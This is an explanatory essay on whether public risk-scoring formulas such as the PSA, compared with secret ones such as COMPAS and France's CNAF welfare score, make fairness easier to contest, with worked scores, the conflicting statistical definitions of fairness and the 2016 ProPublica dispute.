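# Are transparent risk instruments easier to contest for fairness than opaque ones?

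## What risk instruments are and what it means to contest one

A risk instrument is a formula or model that turns facts about a person into a score for how likely a future event is, such as rearrest or an unpaid loan. Its developer uses a large set of past cases with known outcomes to measure how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome, and weights it accordingly. Officials then apply the same weights to new people and often sort the scores into bands such as low, medium and high. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* describes the instruments used in criminal justice as usually much simpler than the neural networks behind modern artificial intelligence.

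Researchers have used statistics to predict reoffending for almost a hundred years, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), and judges in many countries now consult scores when they decide on pretrial release, sentences and probation. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* reports that nearly every US state has adopted such a tool. Welfare offices use scores to choose whom to investigate. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, pays 13.8 million households a month and in 2024 carried out 166,000 checks based on a risk score, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Lenders estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and reject those below a cut-off.

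### A score worked by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps US judges decide, after an arrest, whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 and provides it free. More than 50 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to Good Morning America. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the project that supports its users, has published the whole formula online in a few pages as *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The PSA uses nine factors, all from records rather than an interview, to make three separate predictions: whether the defendant will miss a court hearing, whether police will arrest them again before trial, and whether that new arrest will be for a violent offence.

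Dana, an invented defendant, is 22 and under arrest for shoplifting, with an older charge still open. She has one misdemeanour conviction, missed one hearing last year, and has never received a jail sentence. Her points are below. A dash means the factor does not count towards that prediction.

| Factor | Dana | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
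| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
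| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a second set of tables, which convert the point totals into bands. A total of seven points for a new arrest becomes a score of 5, and the violence flag appears only at four points or more.

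Suppose the prosecutor had dropped the older charge a day before this arrest. Dana's new-arrest total would fall from seven to four, and her score from 5 to 3. Her missed-hearing total would also fall, from four to three, but that score wouldn't change, because three and four points are in the same band. If she had turned 23 before the arrest, her new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 5. If the current charge counted as violent, it would add two points and raise the flag, even with the same history. A defence lawyer can work all of this out by hand before the hearing. But Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits court staff from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires an automated system.

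### Secret formulas and unreadable ones

The PSA counts as transparent here because its full formula is public and a person can work through it by hand. An instrument is opaque if its owner keeps the formula secret, if the formula is too complex to follow even when public, or both. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* separates corporate or state secrecy from the opacity that comes with machine learning at scale, and also counts technical illiteracy as a form of opacity. Including technical illiteracy is fair, since a defendant may not understand a table that her public defender can read in a minute.

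A simple instrument can still be secret. According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, CNAF's earlier score gave each fact about a household a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, added the weights, and converted the total to a figure between 0 and 1. This arithmetic is little harder than the PSA's. Yet the agency refused to disclose the code of the version in use, and published its current code only on 15 January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing over the score. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts and the best-known secret instrument, may also be a simple formula. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* judged from sample tests that its scores could probably be worked out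 with pen and paper.

Rotterdam presents the opposite case. From 2017 the city ranked welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules, and it later gave journalists both the trained model and the code that built it. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a model with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions about the person, and each corrects the errors of the one before. Nobody can work through that by hand, so the reporters had to experiment on the model. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, ran both through the model and compared the scores. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* lists the model as out of use since early 2022.

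The two kinds of opacity, secrecy and complexity, need different remedies. A court order or policy change can end secrecy quickly, but it doesn't make a complex model easier to understand. That takes either a simpler model or a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

### What an operator can disclose

An operator who promises openness may mean any of several things. The list of inputs is the easiest to disclose. The Appeal points out that even the most closely guarded commercial tools have freely available questionnaires and training manuals, but their owners withhold the weights. A list of inputs shows that a tool uses neighbourhood but not how much neighbourhood affects the score. It also leaves out the values an official recorded for a particular person, which Dana needs if she suspects a mistake. The PSA's rules require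 each report to show the person's result on all nine factors. Partnership on AI goes further and asks for a permanent audit trail, open to defendants, lawyers and judges, from which an auditor could reproduce the calculation.

Disclosing the formula means disclosing the weights, the bands and any cut-offs for a given version. CNAF began using a new model in January 2026, replacing one that dated from 2018. A family flagged by the old model in 2024 would need the old weights to check that result. The agency was still defending the confidentiality of its code in court five days after the new model went online, according to a filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026).

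A risk instrument's formula does not show what data it was built from or what its developer chose to predict. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the PSA's developers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half, because in the others the data were incomplete or the court had detained the person. Detained people cannot skip a hearing, so the weights are based on people whom judges had already chosen to release, and a reader cannot learn this from the point table. CNAF built its 2026 model from 12,000 randomly selected files to predict overpayments of at least €600 that had lasted six months or more. The model does not target underpayments, which make up a quarter of the sums that the agency's checks correct. CNAF says it left them out because far fewer of them remain uncorrected after two years, and an objector can dispute that reason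 only because the agency has stated it.

Validation results compare scores with what people went on to do, so they cannot be worked out from the PSA's point table alone. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA on 4,570 cases from one county in South Dakota and included analyses by race and by gender. The Rotterdam reporters similarly had the model itself but no accuracy figures for subgroups. Lighthouse Reports could therefore test whether women scored higher than men, but not whether investigators found more violations among women.

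The last element is how officials use the score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction using the PSA writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, and that the judge makes the final decision. Two counties can therefore give Dana identical scores and treat her quite differently. Rotterdam referred the top tenth of its ranking for investigation, so whether a person was referred depended on everyone else's scores as well as their own. An applicant who knew the formula and all her own data still could not have worked out from them whether she would be investigated.

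### Contesting an instrument and contesting a decision

Dana could make two different complaints. She could argue that the missed hearing belongs in another woman's file. If the court agrees, her missed-hearing score drops from 4 to 3 and her new-arrest score from 5 to 4, and nobody else's score changes. Or she could argue that an unproved charge should not add three points, the heaviest weight of any factor on the new-arrest scale. If she wins, the scores of other defendants with open cases have to change too. In the first complaint, she contests a past decision about one person and seeks to have it reviewed and reversed. In the second, she contests the instrument, which is the scoring rule for everyone to whom officials apply it.

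Huang and Grote (2026) draw much the same distinction in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They use "justification" for whether a model is defensible for a whole population, and "contestability" for information that an affected person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. On their account, showing a serious possibility of error is enough to warrant a review, even without proof that the decision was wrong. The burden of proof also differs. Developers and authorities must show that a model is reliable, and experts check their work, but a person who contests a decision must find the error herself, often against the institution's wishes. Success in one kind of dispute does not guarantee success in the other, because a model may perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against one applicant, or harm a group without harming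 every member.

An applicant can contest a lending decision by arguing that the bank misapplied its own standards or that the standards are wrong. Suppose a bank aims to lend only to people who will repay, and rejects applicants whose estimated chance of repayment falls below a cut-off. An applicant can accept the aim and the cut-off but object that the bank has her salary wrong. She can also object that the cut-off is too strict. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, deal only with errors by the bank's own standards, on the practical ground that most disputes end in negotiation and a lender committed to its principles should correct a breach of them. That is sensible for their purpose, but it leaves out most complaints that a risk instrument is unfair, because those are usually about the standards themselves.

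Both kinds of contest differ from recourse, which takes the decision as correct and advises a person on what they could change to get a better one next time. A rejected borrower can pay off an old loan, but Dana can do very little to change her PSA score, since nearly everything it counts is her age or her past.

The people who apply a readable rule may also be unable to amend it. The PSA's terms forbid local courts to alter its factors or point values. A county that came to share Dana's view of pending charges could rewrite its release matrix or stop using the tool, but it could not cut the three points to one and still call the result a PSA score. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, makes the general point that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, but that the record does not create a right to contest or a procedure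 for doing so.

### Answering to a forum

No one has to respond to the record. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is an official or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor and finally pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency alone does not qualify as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

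Under that definition, a published point table completes only part of the first stage, because it shows the three points for a pending charge without justifying them. It also does not identify the actor. Arnold Ventures supplied the weights, the county adopted them and wrote the matrix, and a judge signed the order, so Dana could read every line of the formula and still not know which of them has to answer her. In France, a forum was in place before the current formula was public. The lawsuit against CNAF's score began in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which can question the agency and rule against it. When the code appeared fifteen months later, the 25 organisations by then involved welcomed it but said that transparency alone was not enough and kept asking for a ban, La Quadrature du Net reports.

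Advocates of open formulas still put disclosure first. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that transparency is more important than fairness and easier to achieve. Is fairness actually easier to dispute when the formula is public, and does publishing the formula make anyone answerable for the scores?

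## The competing definitions of fairness and what each needs to be tested

A challenger who calls a risk instrument unfair needs some idea of what a fair one would do. Researchers have turned the common ideas into precise definitions, most of which compare two groups, such as Black and white defendants. Each definition requires different evidence, so the value of a published formula depends on which one the challenger uses. The challenger needs the formula to test an instrument against some definitions, but not against those that have caused the most argument.

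### Comparing scores with outcomes

Suppose a court labels each defendant high or low risk, and researchers check two years later whom police have arrested again. Predictive parity holds when a high-risk label is right equally often in each group. Statisticians call the share of high-risk labels that turn out right the positive predictive value, or PPV. For groups A and B the condition is:

P(new arrest | high risk, A) = P(new arrest | high risk, B)

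Here P(x | y) is the share of people with y for whom x is true. The moral idea is that a label should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, so that a judge has no reason to interpret it differently for different people.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score instead of a single label. Among people who score 7, for example, the same share of each group should have a new arrest:

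P(new arrest | score s, A) = P(new arrest | score s, B), for every score s

If calibration within groups fails, officials have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, 2016). A calibrated instrument can still lack predictive parity, because a high-risk label covers several scores and one group may have more of its members near the top of the range (Chouldechova, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 2017).

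Error-rate balance starts from what people did and looks back at how the instrument had labelled them. Two Florida theft cases that the US newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 illustrate the two kinds of error. Brisha Borden, who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, scored 8 out of 10 on COMPAS and did not reoffend. Vernon Prater, who had two armed robberies on his record, scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft. Borden counts towards the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest who had a high-risk label. Prater counts towards the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label. Both rates must be equal across groups:

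P(high risk | no new arrest, A) = P(high risk | no new arrest, B)

P(low risk | new arrest, A) = P(low risk | new arrest, B)

The idea behind this is that people who behave alike should face the same chance of a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if law-abiding members of one group get higher scores than law-abiding members of another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the full condition equalized odds and propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the good outcome. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

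### Selection rates, inputs and causes

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, leave outcomes aside. The same share of each group must receive the label:

P(high risk | A) = P(high risk | B)

Statistical parity aims to spread a burden or an opportunity evenly between groups. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object that an operator could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy the definition. They also object that even a perfect prediction would violate it if the groups differ in how often the predicted event happens.

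A challenger can also restrict any of these comparisons to people who are alike in some respect that ought to count, such as criminal record. For false positives, with x standing for the legitimate factors, the condition becomes:

P(high risk | no new arrest, A, x) = P(high risk | no new arrest, B, x)

On this definition, a difference in treatment is unfair only if no legitimate difference explains it. Chouldechova tested this on COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the ratio was 1.72, so those factors explain part of the gap but leave much of it unexplained. Someone still has to decide which factors are legitimate, and whether a long arrest record is one of them is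 clearly open to dispute.

Other definitions concern what goes into the score. Excluding protected traits means that two people who differ only in race or sex must get the same result:

score(x, A) = score(x, B), for any other facts x

Excluding race and sex from a risk instrument appeals to people because neither should count against anyone. Anyone can confirm that the PSA's nine factors include neither. Many people would also exclude proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected trait, but in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) doubt that anyone can clearly define a proxy. Nearly every useful predictor is correlated with group membership to some degree, and some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate.

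They also argue that leaving out a protected trait can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who relied on the scores without adjusting for sex would have detained some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

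Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), concerns what causes a score. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If a is the person's actual group, a′ another group and x everything on record about them, the condition is:

P(prediction if group were a | x, a) = P(prediction if group were a′ | x, a)

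*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains the idea behind it, that group membership should not be a cause of anyone's prediction. This goes further than the Rotterdam reporters' switch from male to female, which left all other inputs unchanged. If Dana had grown up in another ethnic group, she might have lived elsewhere and met the police less often, and the older charge that adds three points to her new-arrest total might not exist. To test the definition, a challenger has to say which of her inputs would have changed and by how much. That requires a causal model, an explicit set of assumptions about what affects what. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that somebody must first decide which imagined worlds to consider and how close each is to the real one.

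### Why the definitions conflict

An instrument usually cannot satisfy all of these definitions at once. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants have different base rates of new arrest, 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Suppose too that the instrument has the same PPV (0.6) and the same false negative rate (0.4) in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
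| Of these, labelled low risk (40%) | 200 | 120 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All high-risk labels, of which 60% are right | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk labels that are wrong | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **200 of 500 = 40%** | **120 of 700 = 17%** |

A person in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as someone in group B who also does. The gap follows from the other numbers, even though nobody set a harsher standard for group A.

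The same steps work for any figures. Let p be the base rate and FNR the false negative rate in a group of N people. The instrument correctly labels p × N × (1 − FNR) people as high risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR, and N cancels out:

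FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's identity. It gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B. If PPV and FNR are equal in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the instrument never wrongly labels anyone high risk or never labels a future arrestee high risk. Moving the cut-off between high and low risk doesn't remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds a gap in the error rates at every cut-off for a calibrated score with these same base rates.

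The designer can choose which quantity to leave unequal. Suppose the instrument had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. It would give group A 300 correct high-risk labels and 100 wrong ones, and group B 180 correct and 140 wrong. A high-risk label would be right 75% of the time in group A and 56% in group B, so a judge who knew this would have reason to give the label less weight for group B.

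Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about three conditions for scores that are probabilities, such as 0.3, instead of labels. The first is a strict form of calibration, under which 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 must have the event. The second requires people who have the event to get the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who don't have it. All three can hold at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the instrument predicts perfectly.

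A few lines of algebra show why. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Suppose that in both groups, people with the event have an average score of h and people without it have an average score of k. Then p = p × h + (1 − p) × k, which rearranges to p × (1 − h) = (1 − p) × k. If h is less than 1, only one value of p fits this equation, so both groups must have the same base rate. Otherwise h is 1 and k is 0, which is perfect prediction. The result holds however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies equally to human judgement. They also proved that the three conditions can all approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

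*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures how large the violations must be, which is useful because a small gap in error rates is less troubling than a large one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed, since people may change their behaviour in response to how an instrument treats them. In any one set of past cases, though, the base rates are already fixed, so the proofs still apply.

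### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues were responding to an argument that began a few months earlier. ProPublica had used Florida's open-records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They calculated error rates from 7,214 defendants they could follow for two years. They counted medium and high scores as higher risk, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets.

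| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that error rates were the wrong measure and that COMPAS had predictive parity. The last row roughly supports Northpointe, because a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants.

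The criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with Northpointe on the statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, but said they were not endorsing COMPAS. They downloaded ProPublica's data and compared rearrest rates within each risk band. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. After accounting for the score, they found that race made no statistically significant difference to the chance of rearrest. Educational and psychological testing usually checks for bias in this way. The rates matched less closely for violent offences. In the high band, police rearrested 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants for a violent offence.

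Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the general COMPAS scale on people awaiting trial, although its developers had built it for people on probation or parole. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to Broward County, which was using the scale on people awaiting trial. Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica for merging three risk bands into two. When they counted only the high band as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between them rose from about two to nearly three. The false negative rates rose to 62% for Black defendants and 80% for white ones.

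Chouldechova's identity explains how both camps could be right about the numbers. Police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones, so a tool with equal PPV had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. She calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping PPV equal would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%.

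The formula was secret throughout. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary, and disclosed only some basics, such as the use of education and employment among its 137 questions. Neither the main accusation nor the replies used the formula's weights. They needed scores, outcomes and race, which the public could get because Florida has a strong open-records law and ProPublica then released its data. In lending, Hardt and colleagues similarly compared error rates by race on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, although the scoring formula was proprietary.

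### What a challenger needs for each definition

The COMPAS dispute involved only some of the definitions, and testing others requires more information. In the table, "scores" includes categories such as "high risk", and "group labels" are records of each person's race, sex or other protected trait.

| Definition | Needed for a test | What the formula would add |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Scores and group labels | Little |
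| Predictive parity | Scores, outcomes and group labels | Little |
| Error-rate balance | Scores, outcomes and group labels | Little |
| Calibration | Scores, outcomes and group labels | Signs that the developer ignored useful information |
| Any of these, given legitimate factors | The same data, plus inputs recording those factors | Which of the factors the score counts |
| Exclusion of protected traits | A complete list of inputs | Proof that the list is complete |
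| Exclusion of proxies | Inputs and group labels | How much weight each suspected proxy has |
| Counterfactual fairness | Inputs, the formula or a way to run it, and a causal model | An essential part of the test |

Equality of selection rates is the easiest definition to check because it doesn't require data on outcomes. Error rates depend on reliable records of what people went on to do, and Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that obtaining such records is not always feasible.

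"Little" applies only if the challenger already has the scores. If an operator withholds them, a challenger with case files can calculate them from a published formula. A public defender's office with several thousand old case files could score every client on the PSA, look up who had a new arrest and calculate the error rates itself. It could not have done that with COMPAS and would have needed the county's records. Dana, who has no case files, could not do it even for the PSA.

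Reading an instrument's formula can reveal discrimination that a calibration test misses. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and scores everyone on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. Yet the bank rejects creditworthy Black applicants because they live in areas with more defaults, much as banks once did through redlining, which is now illegal. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), nobody can detect this kind of manipulation from scores and outcomes alone. Anyone who could read the bank's formula would see that it used only neighbourhood, but they would also need the applicants' incomes and credit histories to prove that the omission had led the bank to deny people loans.

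Hardt and colleagues used two imaginary scoring systems to prove a more general limit. One combines a fact that directly reflects a person's conduct with a fact closely tied to group membership, such as the languages the person speaks at home. The other uses only wealth or income, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether people repay. Only the first looks like profiling. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and group labels follow the same pattern in both systems, so any test that uses only those data must produce the same result for both. They add that the inputs would help little unless someone interprets them or makes assumptions about causes.

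A readable formula with named inputs provides part of that meaning, because a challenger could at least see whether the score counts language or income. It would not show whether counting income is fair.

### Choosing between the definitions

Disclosure cannot settle which definition of fairness is right. ProPublica and Flores and colleagues worked from the same files and got similar numbers, but they still disagreed. If they had had the formula, they could also have argued about its inputs, but the false positive rates would still have been far apart, at 45% and 23%, and the positive predictive values would still have been close, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

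The appropriate definition depends partly on how the score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, calibration for a score that a doctor reads, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. Chouldechova quantifies the effect on penalties. If a high-risk label means a longer penalty and a low-risk label a shorter one, then among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a court in the worked example detained everyone with a high-risk label for 30 days and released the rest, people in group A who don't reoffend would spend about seven days longer in jail, on average, than those in group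 B. If a high-risk label brought help instead of detention, the same gap would favour group A.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject error rates as a measure of fairness altogether. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. Error rates will usually differ under this rule, because they depend on how many people in each group are far above or below the cut-off, as well as on where the cut-off is. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the Broward data, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. If a court detained everyone with at least a 25% risk, the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to replace that cut-off with one of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. If violence mostly harms people from the offender's own community, the harm from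 the more lenient cut-off would fall on Black communities.

They also show that a group's false positive rate can fall without any benefit to the group. In the worked example, 200 of the 500 people in group A who were not arrested again were wrongly labelled high risk. Suppose police begin arresting people in group A for minor drug offences and bring in 300 more low-risk defendants. The court releases all of them, and none is arrested again. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 25%, but the same 200 people are still wrongly labelled and the group now has more arrests.

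This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a double standard, but the rates still matter. Chouldechova's calculation gives the extra detention imposed on people who would not have reoffended, and they serve that time whatever the statistical cause of the unequal rates. The single cut-off also rests on the assumption that wrongful detention does equal harm in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this may be false and that separate cut-offs could then be justified.

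Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates on different grounds. They argue that the requirement shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the operator, who then has a reason to collect better information. That argument is weaker for Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and Goel found that predictions of violent rearrest separated higher-risk from lower-risk people about equally well among Black and white defendants. They could also equalise the false positive rates by worsening the predictions for Black defendants until those predictions were barely better than chance.

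A challenger who accepts the single cut-off has to show that the risk estimates are wrong, either because the developer ignored useful facts, as in the example of the bank and its neighbourhoods, or because the recorded outcomes are misleading.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

The COMPAS figures all count arrests, while a court wants to know about crimes. Many offenders are never arrested. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, this would distort comparisons between groups less, but there is evidence that they don't. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it, according to research cited in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence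 of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020).

Many researchers therefore prefer to count only arrests for violence, reasoning that police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on police reports of more than three million violent incidents in 16 US states. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders largely explained the difference. So a challenger cannot assume that arrests always understate offending by the same group, because this can vary with the crime and the place.

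For COMPAS, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the gap in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method, and argues that biased arrests probably cause it. The gap's size matches earlier estimates of bias in arrests, but the article says this is not conclusive. People who look alike in the data may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

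Unrecorded crime can change the PPV and both error rates. In the worked example, suppose that 200 of the 700 people in group B without a new arrest did commit a crime, while police caught everyone in group A who did. No way of dividing those 200 people between high-risk and low-risk labels makes the groups equal on all three measures, even though both groups then have a true base rate of 50%. If all 200 had low-risk labels, group B's false negative rate rises from 40% to 64%, and its false positive rate rises from 17% to 24%, still far below group A's 40%. If as many as possible had high-risk labels, all 120 of group B's apparent false positives were correct, so its false positive rate is zero and its PPV is 100%, against 60% in group A.

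Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found a similar result in the real COMPAS data. They assumed that white defendants had truly reoffended as often as police rearrested Black defendants, and under most versions of that assumption, the racial gaps grew. Equal reoffending would therefore not refute ProPublica's charge against COMPAS, and might strengthen it.

Police decisions about whom to arrest also matter for the other definitions. A test of equal selection rates doesn't use outcomes, but an instrument trained on arrests will give higher scores to people who resemble those police arrest. Excluding race from the inputs still leaves past arrests, which can act as a proxy for race. A causal model for counterfactual fairness has to include how police choose whom to stop and arrest.

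Comparisons between people with similar records have the same problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) matched people in Harris County by arrest history and found fairly modest bias in risk instruments, but warned that the matching assumes equal arrest rates. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by one group and one in ten by another. A person with two arrests would have committed about 10 offences if they were in the first group and about 20 if they were in the second. An instrument that gives both people the same score looks even-handed only because the comparison leaves out offences that didn't lead to an arrest.

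Publishing a formula doesn't fix this problem, but it can make it easier to raise. According to its documents, the PSA predicts new arrests, so Dana's lawyer can object at once that being arrested is not the same as committing a crime. To show how much the difference matters, she would need estimates of unrecorded offending, which are in neither the point table nor the court's files.

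## The argument that a published formula makes fairness easier to debate

The main definitions of fairness conflict, and for most of them a published formula adds little to a test that uses only scores and outcomes. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless argue, in the 2020 *Harvard Data Science Review* version of their paper, that work on fair scores is stagnating because nobody can agree on what counts as fair, and that courts should first demand a formula people can read.

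### The argument step by step

Their case runs as follows:

1. The definitions of fairness conflict, so no instrument can be fair in every sense.
2. Whichever definition people choose, they can debate a transparent instrument more easily than a secret one.
3. Transparency is also a form of fairness in itself, a procedural one. It is unfair to let an error-prone score change someone's life without giving them a clear explanation that they can verify.
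4. Simple formulas predict reoffending as accurately as complicated or secret ones, so courts lose nothing by insisting on them.
5. Transparency should therefore come before the other forms of fairness.

The conflict between definitions does not support this conclusion on its own. A court could accept the conflict and still decide that one definition, such as equal false positive rates, matters most when the penalty is jail. If simple formulas are as accurate as opaque ones, the court may not have to rank transparency above fairness, because it can look for a readable formula that also meets its chosen definition. The argument does support a weaker rule, that an operator needs a good reason to use an opaque instrument. Garrett and Rudin (2024) defend that rule for US criminal cases in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They want the government to justify any system that lawyers, judges and jurors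 cannot fully understand, and they don't assume that courts should use such systems at all.

The claim about procedure doesn't depend on the others. A score could have equal error rates and still be wrong about a defendant because a clerk mistyped her record. Rudin and colleagues cite Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole based on a COMPAS score with a wrong input and could not show that the mistake had changed the score. Simple scoring systems don't prevent such mistakes. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple one. The court released him before trial, and he then killed a bystander.

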